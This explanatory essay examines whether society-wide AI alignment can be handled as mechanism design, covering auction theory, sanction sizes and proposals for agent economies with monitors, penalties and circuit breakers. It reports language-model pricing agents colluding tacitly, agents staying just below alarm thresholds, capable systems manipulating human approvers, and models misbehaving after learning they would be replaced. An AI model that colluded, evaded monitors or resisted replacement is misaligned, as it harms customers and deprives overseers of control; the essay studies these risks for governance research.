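# Can society-level AI alignment be treated as a mechanism design problem?

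## What does it mean to treat a society's alignment as a mechanism design problem?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Most economists instead take an institution, such as a market or a tax, and predict what self-interested people will do under it. Governments have used mechanism design to sell radio spectrum, and American hospitals use it to fill junior doctors' posts. Some AI researchers now want to apply it to large populations of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to buy, sell, negotiate and carry out other tasks with little supervision. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) recasts AI safety as a mechanism design problem in which the aim is to change agents' incentives across a whole collective.

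### Two kinds of alignment

"Aligning" AI usually means aligning a single system. Such a system has intent alignment when it tries to do what its user or developer wants. Society-level alignment is a property of the whole system of people, institutions and AI agents, and it holds for as long as that system continues to serve human interests. A society can have many intent-aligned AI systems and still lack society-level alignment, and pricing is a good example.

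*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulated a market in which each firm handed its pricing to a separate language model. Each model was told, in lay terms, to maximise its own firm's long-term profit, with no suggestion of collusion or retaliation and no mention that the competitor was a machine. After each period, a model saw everyone's prices and its own firm's sales, and it could communicate with its rival only through the prices it set. Prices soon rose well above the competitive level, meaning the level firms would reach if they met only once and each set the price that was best for itself. The same thing happened with the newer model GPT-5.2.

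Each model did what its owner asked, and customers paid higher prices as a result. The models set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues rewound a simulation and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, the model set substantially higher prices. Instructions that repeated the point about long-term profit also led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned selling more by charging less. Stressing the owner's goal therefore raised prices for customers, and it is hard to see how more intent alignment would have helped them.

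High prices are not inevitable, though. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods. In this setting, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, and standard learning algorithms usually drive prices down close to cost. Language-model agents that read the raw price history, including rivals' prices, and posted one price every period kept prices high. Other agents read summaries and, every 25 or 50 periods, issued a probability distribution from which the software drew prices. These agents competed prices down when they faced copies of themselves. Whether customers got a fair price therefore depended partly on what information the agents received and how they set prices, both of which a mechanism designer can change.

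Some researchers fear a much larger version of the same pattern, called gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over work that institutions once needed people to do. This could happen without any single system rebelling.

### Designing without knowing

Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for founding and developing mechanism design. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory. The designer is whoever chooses the rules, such as a seller picking an auction format, the framers of a constitution setting election rules, or a home buyer and a builder writing their own contract. Usually the designer doesn't know which outcome is best, so can't simply order it. The answer depends on private information, such as what people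 want or what an object is worth to them, and the people who hold that information have their own reasons to misreport it.

In Maskin's example, an energy authority chooses one fuel for two consumers. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety. Their rankings of the fuels depend on whether they give most weight to the present (state 1) or the future (state 2).

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
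|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. This rule is a social choice function, which gives the desired outcome for each possible set of preferences and circumstances. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority does not.

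The authority could ask Alice and Bob which state they are in, then choose oil if both say "state 1", gas if both say "state 2", and toss a coin if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas in both states, so she will always say "state 2". Bob prefers oil in both, so he will always say "state 1". The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time. Its rules are not what economists call incentive compatible, which would require that each participant does best by reporting truthfully or acting as prescribed.

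Suppose the authority stops asking about the state. Instead, Alice picks a row of the following grid, Bob picks a column at the same time, and the authority supplies the fuel in the cell they select.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice, expecting left, picks top because she prefers oil to nuclear, so they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob does, since she now prefers nuclear to oil and gas to coal. Bob, expecting bottom, picks right, so they get gas. Each pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing its own action alone. The authority gets the outcome it wanted in both states, even though neither consumer considered the authority's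 wishes.

Some goals can't be achieved with any such grid. Maskin proved that rules can deliver a social choice function in this way only if the function is monotonic. Roughly, this means that if an outcome is right in one state, it must also be right in any other state where it hasn't fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking.

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) describes a mechanism as the moves open to each player and the outcome that follows from each combination of moves. The players' preferences over those outcomes are not part of the mechanism. The designer takes them as given and changes which actions best satisfy them, whereas most work on AI alignment uses training to change what a system is disposed to do. The two approaches can be combined. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) states that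 "no polity has ever relied on good character alone" and calls the two approaches complements.

A designer cannot try every possible set of rules, but the revelation principle makes the search manageable. Whatever result people reach in equilibrium under some set of rules, a designer can also reach by asking them for their private information under rules that make honesty their best strategy. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) proves this by imagining a mediator who knows each person's strategy under the original rules. People tell the mediator the truth, and the mediator works out what lies they would have told and what actions they would have ended up taking, then recommends those actions. Anyone who gained by deceiving the mediator would also have gained by changing their strategy in the original game, which is a contradiction because that strategy was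 already their best. The designer therefore only needs to search among truthful mechanisms, and if none of them reaches the goal, no mechanism will.

Sometimes no mechanism can both keep people honest and secure every worthwhile trade. Myerson gives the example of a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $100 or $20. Each trader knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Both can gain from a trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. A mediator could set the price halfway between the reported values, which looks fair, but a seller with a value of $0 would then expect a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. Even the best plan that treats the two traders alike and keeps both honest leaves a 1 in 12 chance that a worthwhile trade falls through.

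### Why a bidder would tell the truth

The best-known truthful mechanism is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to Carol and 60 to Dan, and each bids that amount. Carol wins and pays 60, for a net gain of 40.

She could not have done better by bidding differently. Had she bid 80 or 150, she would still have won and paid 60. Had she bid 50, Dan would have won, and she would have lost her gain of 40. Her bid affects only whether she wins. If she wins, she pays what Dan bid, so she cannot lower her price by bidding less than her true value. Dan could not have done better than bidding truthfully either. To win, he would have had to bid over 100 and then pay 100 for something worth 60 to him.

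The same argument holds for any numbers. Bidding something other than one's value changes the outcome only when the best rival bid falls between the two. A bidder who bid above her value then wins at a loss, and one who bid below it misses a profitable purchase. *Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom, 2020) calls bidding one's value a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. This is stronger than Nash equilibrium, since Carol doesn't need to guess what Dan will bid. If the winner paid her own bid, Carol would have to guess, because her best bid would be just above Dan's. The second-price auction gives the painting to the person who values it most without the auctioneer having to know who that is.

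Bidding truthfully is best for each bidder acting alone, but two bidders acting together can do better. If Dan agreed to bid 10 in return for a share of the savings, Carol would pay 10, and they would have 50 to divide at the seller's expense. The pricing agents achieved a similar result without any agreement, and Fish and colleagues report similar results when language models bid in auctions where the winner pays its own bid.

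### Economists as engineers

Economists began to take responsibility for the detailed rules of working markets in the 1990s. Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, compares the work to building suspension bridges, where the elementary physics covers only gravity and rigid beams but the engineer also has to deal with wind, water and soil. Roth led the redesign of the clearinghouse that matches new American doctors to hospitals, which adopted the new procedure in 1997 and has since used it to place over 20,000 doctors a year. For the US communications regulator, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson devised an auction that sells many spectrum licences at once over repeated rounds. According to Stanford University (2020), the first one, in 1994, raised $617 million for 10 licences in 47 rounds. *The Greatest Auction Ever*, a US National Science Foundation interview with Milgrom, puts the total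 from US spectrum auctions at over $100 billion. Economists have also designed markets that work without prices. Ethical objections rule out paying for kidneys, and the Nobel Prize's *Stable matching* (2012) describes how designers instead arrange chains of donations when donors do not match the patients they came to help. Other markets have failed badly. California left wholesale electricity prices free while regulating what utilities could charge consumers, and when wholesale prices shot up, the utilities came close to bankruptcy. Roth also warns that whether anyone adopts a design depends partly on politics.

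### From bidders to AI agents

Applying the framework to AI requires filling each of its roles, and some are much easier to fill than others.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers systems in which a supervising agent assigns subtasks to other agents and combines their answers. The designer of such a system is the person who built it, or a higher-level agent that sets the rules for coordination. An economy has no single designer. Legislatures, competition authorities, AI developers and the platforms on which agents trade each write some of the rules, and they do not answer to one another.

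The objective gets harder to state as the system grows. For a team of agents, it is the user's task. For a pricing market, it might be a price close to cost, which a regulator can write down and check. Ghoroghi works at an intermediate scale, on buildings whose owners, occupants, operators and regulators want partly different things and increasingly have AI agents acting for them. For a whole society, the objective is that the system should keep serving human interests, and no one has turned that into a social choice function.

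The participants include the AI agents and the people or firms behind most of them, so the designer can aim rules at either. A fine on a firm should deter a pricing agent that pursues only the firm's profit, provided the agent takes the fine into account. The fine may do little to deter an agent with aims of its own, and Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models appeared to have such aims. The participants also change as agents from different vendors come and go.

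Rauba and colleagues list several things about an AI agent that a supervisor cannot readily see: the material in its context window (the limited stretch of text it can take in at once), the computation inside the model, and the reasoning behind an answer, which the agent may reveal selectively or not at all. Economists divide such gaps into hidden information, which leads to adverse selection, and hidden action, which leads to moral hazard. They have remedies for both, such as screening participants beforehand or paying for results when effort is invisible. A designer can also rerun an AI agent with different thoughts, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents, which no auctioneer could do with a human bidder. But a regulator would still need to know where to look. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing an agent's prompt and underlying model is not enough, because the way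 a firm deploys the agent also shapes its prices.

The remaining part of the mechanism is the enforcer. Pierucci and colleagues propose monitoring agents while they run and attaching rewards and sanctions to what they do. Where agents control physical equipment, Ghoroghi would go further and put a simulation of the building between an agent's decision and the machinery, so that forbidden commands never take effect. This would work even on an agent that penalties don't deter. But the simulation can be wrong, and Ghoroghi acknowledges that someone has to govern it too. According to Ghoroghi, buildings are also one of the few settings where such a physical checkpoint is available.

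### Three assumptions

The auction example worked because it rested on three assumptions. Each of the main objections to treating society-level alignment as mechanism design is aimed at one of them.

**An agreed objective.** The example assumed that the painting should go to whoever values it most. The seller might prefer the highest revenue, which Maskin lists as a rival standard for judging auctions, and Dan might object that a bid measures wealth as much as desire. Mechanism design offers ways to implement a social choice function once someone has supplied it, and that person is likely to be the designer. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's public summary of the theory, says we should expect the choice of institution to reflect the designer's interests.

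Mechanism design assumes that participants cannot alter the rules. Carol could choose her bid, but not how the auctioneer turned bids into prices. Hurwicz points out that people who think a Nash equilibrium enforces itself are assuming that players consider only legal moves. Real players may also cheat, and enforcement succeeds, in Hurwicz's terms, when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. Players may also try to change the rules, especially if they have grown rich under them.

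**An enforcer who keeps to the rules.** Hurwicz adds that the same people assume there is some machinery that produces the outcomes the rules specify. Myerson assumes that his mediator is "trustworthy." Both are describing what economists call commitment, the designer's ability to bind itself to apply the announced rules even when it would later prefer not to. Carol has reason to bid 100 only if she believes that the auctioneer, after seeing her bid, will charge her 60 and not invent a rival bid of 99.

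## What have researchers proposed to build?

An auction house already has rules, an auctioneer and a way to collect payment, but someone would have to create the equivalents for an economy of AI agents. Since September 2025, researchers have published proposals for different parts of this work, from the layout of a whole economy to the size of a single fine.

### A sandbox economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They call the linked digital markets where this would happen a "sandbox economy". Such an economy is intentional if people design it for a purpose, and emergent if it arises as a by-product of many firms adopting agents. It is permeable if it and the human economy can affect each other, and impermeable if they can't.

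Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead to an emergent, fully permeable economy, in which agents simply join the existing one. They fear something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading apparently set off a sudden market collapse. Sealing the agents off completely would contain a crash but make them useless, since an agent couldn't book its user a hotel room. They therefore favour an intentional economy with a few controlled links to the existing one. For instance, agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision.

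Auctions would settle conflicts between users. Suppose two people's assistants want the same holiday flat for the same week. One assistant gives way in return for agent currency, and later spends it on something its user cares about more. If users could buy as much of the currency as they liked, the rich would win most of these contests. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose giving every user the same amount to begin with, an idea they take from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Agents would then bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue.

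The outcome should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that no user prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets make this likely. Suppose Erin and Farid each start with 100 tokens, and bidding settles at 70 for an hour of computing time and 40 for a dataset. Erin buys the hour and keeps 30 tokens, while Farid buys the dataset and keeps 60. Each could have afforded what the other has but chose something else, so neither has reason to envy the other.

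This reasoning assumes that each agent knows what its user wants and bids well. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys, and they cite early studies in which more capable agents negotiated better deals. Equal budgets don't remove that advantage. They also don't help people without an agent, who the team says would need some further mechanism.

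An auction serves whatever users want, whereas a "mission economy" would reward agents for work towards a public goal, such as slowing climate change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest small trials first, such as running a university campus's electricity grid or sharing out water in a farming district. Agents might collect the rewards without doing the useful work, and progress on one mission might set back another. The scheme also presumes that someone has already chosen the mission, and the researchers say only that the goals must have been "decided upon appropriately."

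Enforcement would begin by requiring users to prove that each account belongs to a different person. Otherwise, one person could open a thousand accounts and collect a thousand budgets. Agents would carry digital credentials recording, for example, the transactions they had completed, and regulators could revoke the credentials. AI overseers would watch the market and enforce simple rules as trades happened. They would pass suspicious cases to automated adjudicators that could freeze an account or a transaction, and human experts would take only the hardest or most serious cases. This division of labour makes sense given the speed of trading, but it means machines would decide nearly every case.

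### Taxes, deposits and circuit breakers

Three months later, much of the same team turned from fairness to safety in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will be a single system that one company builds and can test before release. The paper argues that AGI might instead emerge from a network of narrower agents that hire one another. For example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth assemble a financial report that none of them could produce alone. If the network's abilities kept growing, people might not notice at once that it had become generally intelligent.

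The team proposes four layers of protection: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Several imperfect layers can make a strong defence if they don't all fail for the same reason. The market-design layer is the closest to mechanism design, and much of it adapts tools that governments and exchanges already use on people.

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm their actions do to others. Tomašev and colleagues propose applying one to a database that many agents share. An agent that fills the database with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so the software would charge a higher fee for a new entry the more closely it resembled existing ones. An entry that was 95% redundant would cost much more to add than a new, verifiable one.

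Suppose an entry is worth 2 to its author but does 5 in harm to other users. The author would add it if there were no tax, but not if the tax were 5. The author would still add an entry worth 8 that does the same harm, and should, because it does more good than harm. Setting the tax therefore requires estimating only the harm, because each agent can judge its own benefit. That estimate can still be hard to make. The team points out that duplicates are sometimes useful, and that each kind of database would need its own way of valuing information.

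The other market rules deal with particular ways in which an agent economy could go wrong:

- **Spam.** Agents can make offers or probe one another's defences at almost no cost. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage them from doing so millions of times.
- **Cheap, unsafe agents.** Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut it. Safety certificates would let buyers recognise the careful agent and pay more for it.
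- **Untraceable agents.** Every agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner before it could trade, as would any agent that it helped to create. A fine could then reach a person or company even if the agent itself was indifferent to money.
- **Owners who can't or won't pay.** An agent would leave a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task. It would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.
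- **Runaway cascades.** Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading when signs of danger crossed a threshold. They could raise one agent's transaction costs or, at the extreme, pause all non-essential activity.

Tomašev and colleagues would also separate the market from the open internet and the financial system, and require people to approve any output that affected the outside world. They acknowledge that problems could spread through every connection that makes the market useful, and that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the approvers.

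Many parties would enforce the rules in this plan, including automated monitors, certified human overseers, licensed private auditors, insurers and governments. The team acknowledges that the plan would still need some central machinery, which powerful people or the agents themselves might gain influence over, and that many of the measures remain undeveloped. The paper is best read as a list of possible measures, since it does not work out how large the taxes and deposits should be or whether the rules would undermine one another.

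### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues adopt the research agenda of *Distributional AGI Safety* and develop one part of it, the system of penalties, in much more detail. Their main tool is the governance graph, a published diagram that shows the statuses an agent can have and what moves it from one to another. In their fullest example, an agent starts as active and moves to warned, then fined, then suspended if it repeatedly breaks the rules. The graph also has routes back to active status.

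A machine-readable document called the manifest sets out the standings, the rules and the penalties. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations, and another, the Controller, imposes the consequences. In a companion paper, Pierucci and colleagues show how this works in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much of each of two products to make. One rule requires each firm to choose its quantities independently. If a firm breaks that rule, its standing changes from active to warned.

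After each round, the Oracle examines the public record of quantities, prices and market shares. If it finds signs that the firms have divided the market, each leaving one product largely to the other, it opens a case that cites the rule and the evidence. A program in the manifest then selects a penalty. The Controller checks that the manifest allows this penalty for a firm of that standing and that any waiting period has passed. It then applies the penalty and records everything in a log that accepts additions but no changes. Warnings and suspensions expire with time, and a fined firm can also regain good standing through good behaviour. The software shows each firm its standing and the penalties it faces, but never alters the firm's decisions. The arrangement reduced collusion in the simulated market.

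Instructing the agents not to collude would be much easier than using a governance graph, but it would depend on the agents being disposed to obey. Pierucci and colleagues explain the difference with a scheme that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for classifying institutions. In this scheme, a norm states who must do what, and when, and a rule adds an "or else," a penalty for not complying. An instruction in an agent's prompt is only a norm, and the governance graph adds the penalty that it lacks.

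A graph can be too simple or too elaborate. With only two standings, active and suspended, the designer has about three settings to choose, but a minor pricing oddity brings the same suspension as a blatant cartel. Aggressive agents might then tolerate an occasional suspension, while cautious ones avoid legitimate competition. Four standings allow milder and harsher responses but need at least 18 settings. Each addition also gives agents more to understand and exploit.

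The manifest partly commits the designer to the rules. The Controller can impose only the penalties that the manifest lists, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the manifest would reveal any later change. Whoever runs the software could still switch it off or publish a new manifest. The fingerprint helps outsiders notice a broken commitment, but they would need some other power to do anything about it.

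The two teams disagree about how much to publish. Pierucci and colleagues want agents to be able to foresee every consequence and auditors to be able to check every rule. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from agents and keep changing them, because an agent that knows the alarm threshold can stay just below it. Tax authorities compromise by publishing the penalties for evasion but not what triggers an audit. Designers of a governance graph could do the same, although agents would then have to guess how likely the Oracle was to catch them.

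### How large must a sanction be?

The mathematics behind the graph is short. Pierucci and colleagues define an agent's payoff under the institution as

new payoff = old payoff − sanction

where the sanction is zero for an agent that behaves as prescribed. Suppose two agents add entries to a shared database. Checking an entry first takes effort, and unchecked entries spoil the database for the other agent. In each cell of this table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

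| | B checks | B doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| **A doesn't check** | 30, 0 | 15, 15 |

A earns more by not checking, whether B checks (30 against 20) or doesn't (15 against 0), and the same is true for B. So neither checks, and each gets 15, although each would get 20 if both checked. A designer who wants both to check must offset the gain of 10 that either could make by stopping. Suppose the designer imposes a sanction of 12 for not checking.

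| | B checks | B doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 20, 20 | 0, 18 |
| **A doesn't check** | 18, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B checks, A now gets 20 from checking and 18 from not checking, so A checks too. The same holds for B, so the desired outcome, in which both check, is now a Nash equilibrium.

The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose everyone is behaving as the designer wants, and let G be the largest gain that any agent could make by changing its own behaviour alone. An agent that deviates gains at most G and incurs the sanction. If the sanction is larger than G, the agent is worse off than if it had complied, so the outcome the designer wants is a Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever the agents' motives, as long as the payoffs include everything they care about.

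Pierucci and colleagues also write that sanctions would make compliance a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do. Their proof does not establish that. In the second table, an agent that expects the other not to check gets 3 from not checking and 0 from checking, so it is also a Nash equilibrium for neither to check. Two agents that already don't check could continue that way, even though they are sanctioned every time. To rule this out, the sanction would have to exceed 15, the most an agent can gain by not checking across all the other agent's possible choices. A designer who considered only the gain from not checking when the other agent checks would set the sanction too low to change the behavior of agents that already don't check.

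So far the Oracle has caught every violation. If it catches only some, an agent will weigh the gain against the average cost, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction. Deterrence requires

probability of detection × sanction > gain from deviating

If the gain is 10, the sanction must exceed 10 when detection is certain, 40 when the chance of detection is one in four, and 1,000 when it is one in a hundred. In their companion paper, Pierucci and colleagues apply a version of this condition to collusion, where the gain is how much more a firm earns by dividing the market than by competing.

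Economists have reasoned in this way about human offenders for decades. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Offenders may therefore have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Governments can respond by catching more offenders or by punishing them more heavily. Catching more of them requires spending on police and courts, so heavy sanctions with little monitoring seem cheaper.

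That trade-off has limits. An enforcer can take at most 50 from an owner who has 50, even if the sanction is 1,000, which is a good reason to demand the deposits that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that a change in the chance of conviction affects crime more than a change in the punishment. The formula can't explain such a difference, because in it doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the sanction.

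False alarms raise the necessary sanction further. Suppose the Oracle catches a quarter of violators but also wrongly accuses one compliant agent in 20. Complying then lowers the chance of a sanction from 25% to 5%, rather than to zero, so deterring a gain of 10 takes a sanction above 50. Compliant agents would pay some of those sanctions and might leave the market as a result.

Pierucci and colleagues measure the gain from collusion per round but the probability of detection over a monitoring window. If the window lasts five rounds, a firm gaining 10 a round can collect 50 before it faces any penalty. With a one-in-four chance of detection over the whole window, the sanction would have to exceed 200 to deter the firm. Applying the formula to a single round's gain would give only 40.

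Pierucci and colleagues describe their sanction as a Pigouvian correction, but the designer needs different information to set it. A Pigouvian tax depends on the harm to others, whereas a sanction that has to stop the behaviour altogether depends on what the agent stands to gain. A regulator can estimate this for a firm that wants profit, but the gain is much harder to estimate when the agent's aims are unknown. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) begins to develop a theory for agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know.

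This dependence on gains also weakens one of the main arguments for governance graphs. Pierucci and colleagues contend that checking an institution is easier than checking the agents in it. Agents that are safe alone may be harmful together, so a safety inspector would have to examine every pair, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 agents. They argue that the designer would verify the graph only once, however many agents joined, and then just track each agent's standing. But the designer must also verify that sanctions exceed the gains from deviating, and those gains can change with the population. A more capable newcomer may find a more profitable violation, and a larger group may find new ways to collude. The designer would therefore have to keep checking the sanctions as agents came and went.

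### Changing the trade itself

A sanction works only if someone detects the violation. Some researchers would rather redesign the market to make the unwanted behaviour unprofitable. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) focuses on the "market core", its term for the rules a trading venue uses to accept, rank and match orders.

Many exchanges process orders one at a time, with the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest first. Suppose a seller is offering a share at 100 when news arrives that makes it worth 103. The fastest agent can buy at 100 before the seller withdraws the offer, so an agent can profit by being a millisecond faster than everyone else. A frequent batch auction instead gathers the orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. Agents then compete mainly on price, and nobody has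 to monitor them for unfair speed, because being faster within the interval gives no advantage. The drawback is that prices adjust a little less smoothly.

Inverso and colleagues want designers to specify such rules in a formal language, so that they can reason about every possible sequence of orders, whereas a simulation would sample only some. A designer might verify, for example, that the venue never finishes processing while one trader still bids 101 and another still asks 100. The method is less useful for determining whether agents will collude or withdraw from trading in a crisis, since that depends on their behaviour as well as on the rules. The venue's operator would presumably set the rules, and the matching software would enforce them by executing only the trades they allow.

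In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) propose mediators that act earlier, when people choose which agents to deploy. A mediator could influence this choice by banning some options, attaching payments to them, recommending combinations or revealing information. In one example, two parties send AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Without a mediator, both choose cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first party gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party is slightly worse off, so it has a reason to oppose the ban.

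A mediator can sometimes influence agents' choices by promising a payment that it never has to make. In another of their examples, two parties' agents can communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format, and each party loses 2 if the formats don't match. If both use language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the structured format, these payoffs are reversed. The mediator promises the first party a bonus of 6 if it chooses language and the other doesn't. Language is then the first party's best choice whatever the second party does, because it yields 5 instead of −2 if the second party also chooses language, and 4 instead of 3 if it doesn't. The second party sees this and chooses language too, so the mediator doesn't have to pay the bonus.

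The promise works only if both parties believe that the mediator would pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no central authority that could make or enforce such payments. The mediator also has to favour one party. It could have offered the bonus to the second party for choosing the structured format, which would have produced an equally large total and given the second party the 5.

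### The missing designer

All five proposals place safeguards in the agents' environment and aim to make good behaviour the profitable choice. None relies entirely on knowing what happens inside an agent, though *Distributional AGI Safety* also calls for each agent to be aligned and open to inspection. The proposals cover in much less detail who would choose the rules.

Pierucci and colleagues assign the task to an "institutional modeller," who searches for the graph that works best in a particular market. They describe the expertise the modeller would need, but not who would appoint them or decide what "best" means. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, the mediator wants the highest total payoff. A real platform might prefer higher fees, and it would decide which tools to ban.

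Tomašev and colleagues observe that the sandbox economy's permeability results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls it. If most firms connected their agents to the outside economy only through the guarded crossings, a firm that connected its agents directly could gain an advantage, and others might follow. Someone would have to solve this collective action problem to create the sandbox before a designer could govern its market.

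Narrower proposals can be more definite about who the designer and participants are. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the designer is a regulator and the participants are the companies that provide AI models, which makes it a conventional mechanism design problem. An agent economy that crossed borders would have several such regulators, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that without common standards, badly behaved agents could find safe havens.

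## Do AI agents respond to incentives in the way the theory needs?

Nearly all of these proposals rely on agents or their owners doing less of something when they gain less from it. The proof that a large enough sanction deters violations, for example, assumes that each agent subtracts the sanction from what it would otherwise gain. This doesn't require selfishness. The energy authority's grid would have worked just as well if Alice had ranked the fuels out of concern for her neighbours. But her ranking had to be consistent, and the fuel she expected from each row had to affect which row she picked. Researchers have looked for both properties in language models, with mixed results.

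### Three places where an incentive can act

An incentive can influence an AI agent through its owner's profits. If a regulator fines a firm for what its purchasing agent did, the firm might rewrite the agent's instructions, switch to another model or withdraw the agent. The agent doesn't need to know about the fine. But someone has to trace the violation to an owner with money to lose, and the owner has to work out how to prevent another. That could take weeks or months, during which the agent might make thousands more purchases.

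A developer can change the model itself through training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising these rewards need not cost money. The developer needs a reward that measures the right behaviour and access to the model's internal parameters, which a regulator or trading platform seldom has. A new round of training is slow, but it changes every copy of the updated model.

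The quickest option is to tell the running agent what will happen if it breaks a rule, as the governance graph's software does, because the message can change the agent's next decision. But the agent has to understand the message and give it weight, and the effect may end when the text drops out of the context window.

Withholding permissions also works quickly, and it doesn't depend on the agent weighing consequences. An agent without access to a bank account can't spend the money in it, whatever it has learned to prefer.

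### Kolt's objection

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that pay and penalties will work on AI agents as they do on people. A bonus motivates an employee who wants money, but Kolt considers this kind of self-interest "arguably absent" in AI agents. Developers might be able to build it in, but an agent that cared about its own wealth would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem bonuses are supposed to solve.

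Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A customer service agent might misstate a company's policy because it has never seen a similar question. Offering it a reward for accuracy would not give it the missing knowledge.

This objection is strong against relying on incentives for the running agent, but weaker against fining its owner. A company that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent, or to pass difficult questions to a person. The agent doesn't have to want money for itself either. If its owner has told it to keep costs down, a fine on the owner is another cost to avoid, and their interests don't conflict.

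Rauba and colleagues think agents can have aims of their own. They cite simulations in which models from several developers misbehaved after learning they were about to be replaced. If an agent does act to keep itself running, the threat of suspension might deter it when a fine would not, but the agent would also have a reason to hide its violations.

### What "AI preferences" might mean

Bergemann and colleagues offer three readings of the phrase. On the literal reading, a model's preferences are whatever its training reinforced. This fits how developers build models, but it doesn't help a regulator identify the preferences, because it is hard to work out what such a complicated series of rewards has produced.

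On the metaphorical reading, an AI agent's preferences are a summary of its stable choices. Economists describe shoppers this way without examining their brains. The summary helps a mechanism designer only if the choices are stable.

On the normative reading, capable agents should maximise a consistent set of preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Bergemann and colleagues expect strong AI systems that compete in markets to avoid such losses. This is a forecast, and an agent with inconsistent preferences could survive for a long time if no one were able to exploit it.

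### Are models' choices coherent?

Economists test whether choices are coherent by looking for contradictions among them. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when basket B is cheaper, and later buys B when A is cheaper. No fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases, because the shopper paid extra for a different basket each time.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-3.5. In each set of 25 decisions, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices varied. The researchers scored how consistent its choices were, with 1 meaning no contradictions. GPT-3.5 averaged at least 0.997 in all four kinds of decision, while Americans who took the same version of the test averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The researchers then quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left every budget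 unchanged. In decisions about dividing money between itself and another person, the model's average score fell from 0.997 to 0.698. Rewording the prices also made people less consistent, but their scores fell less.

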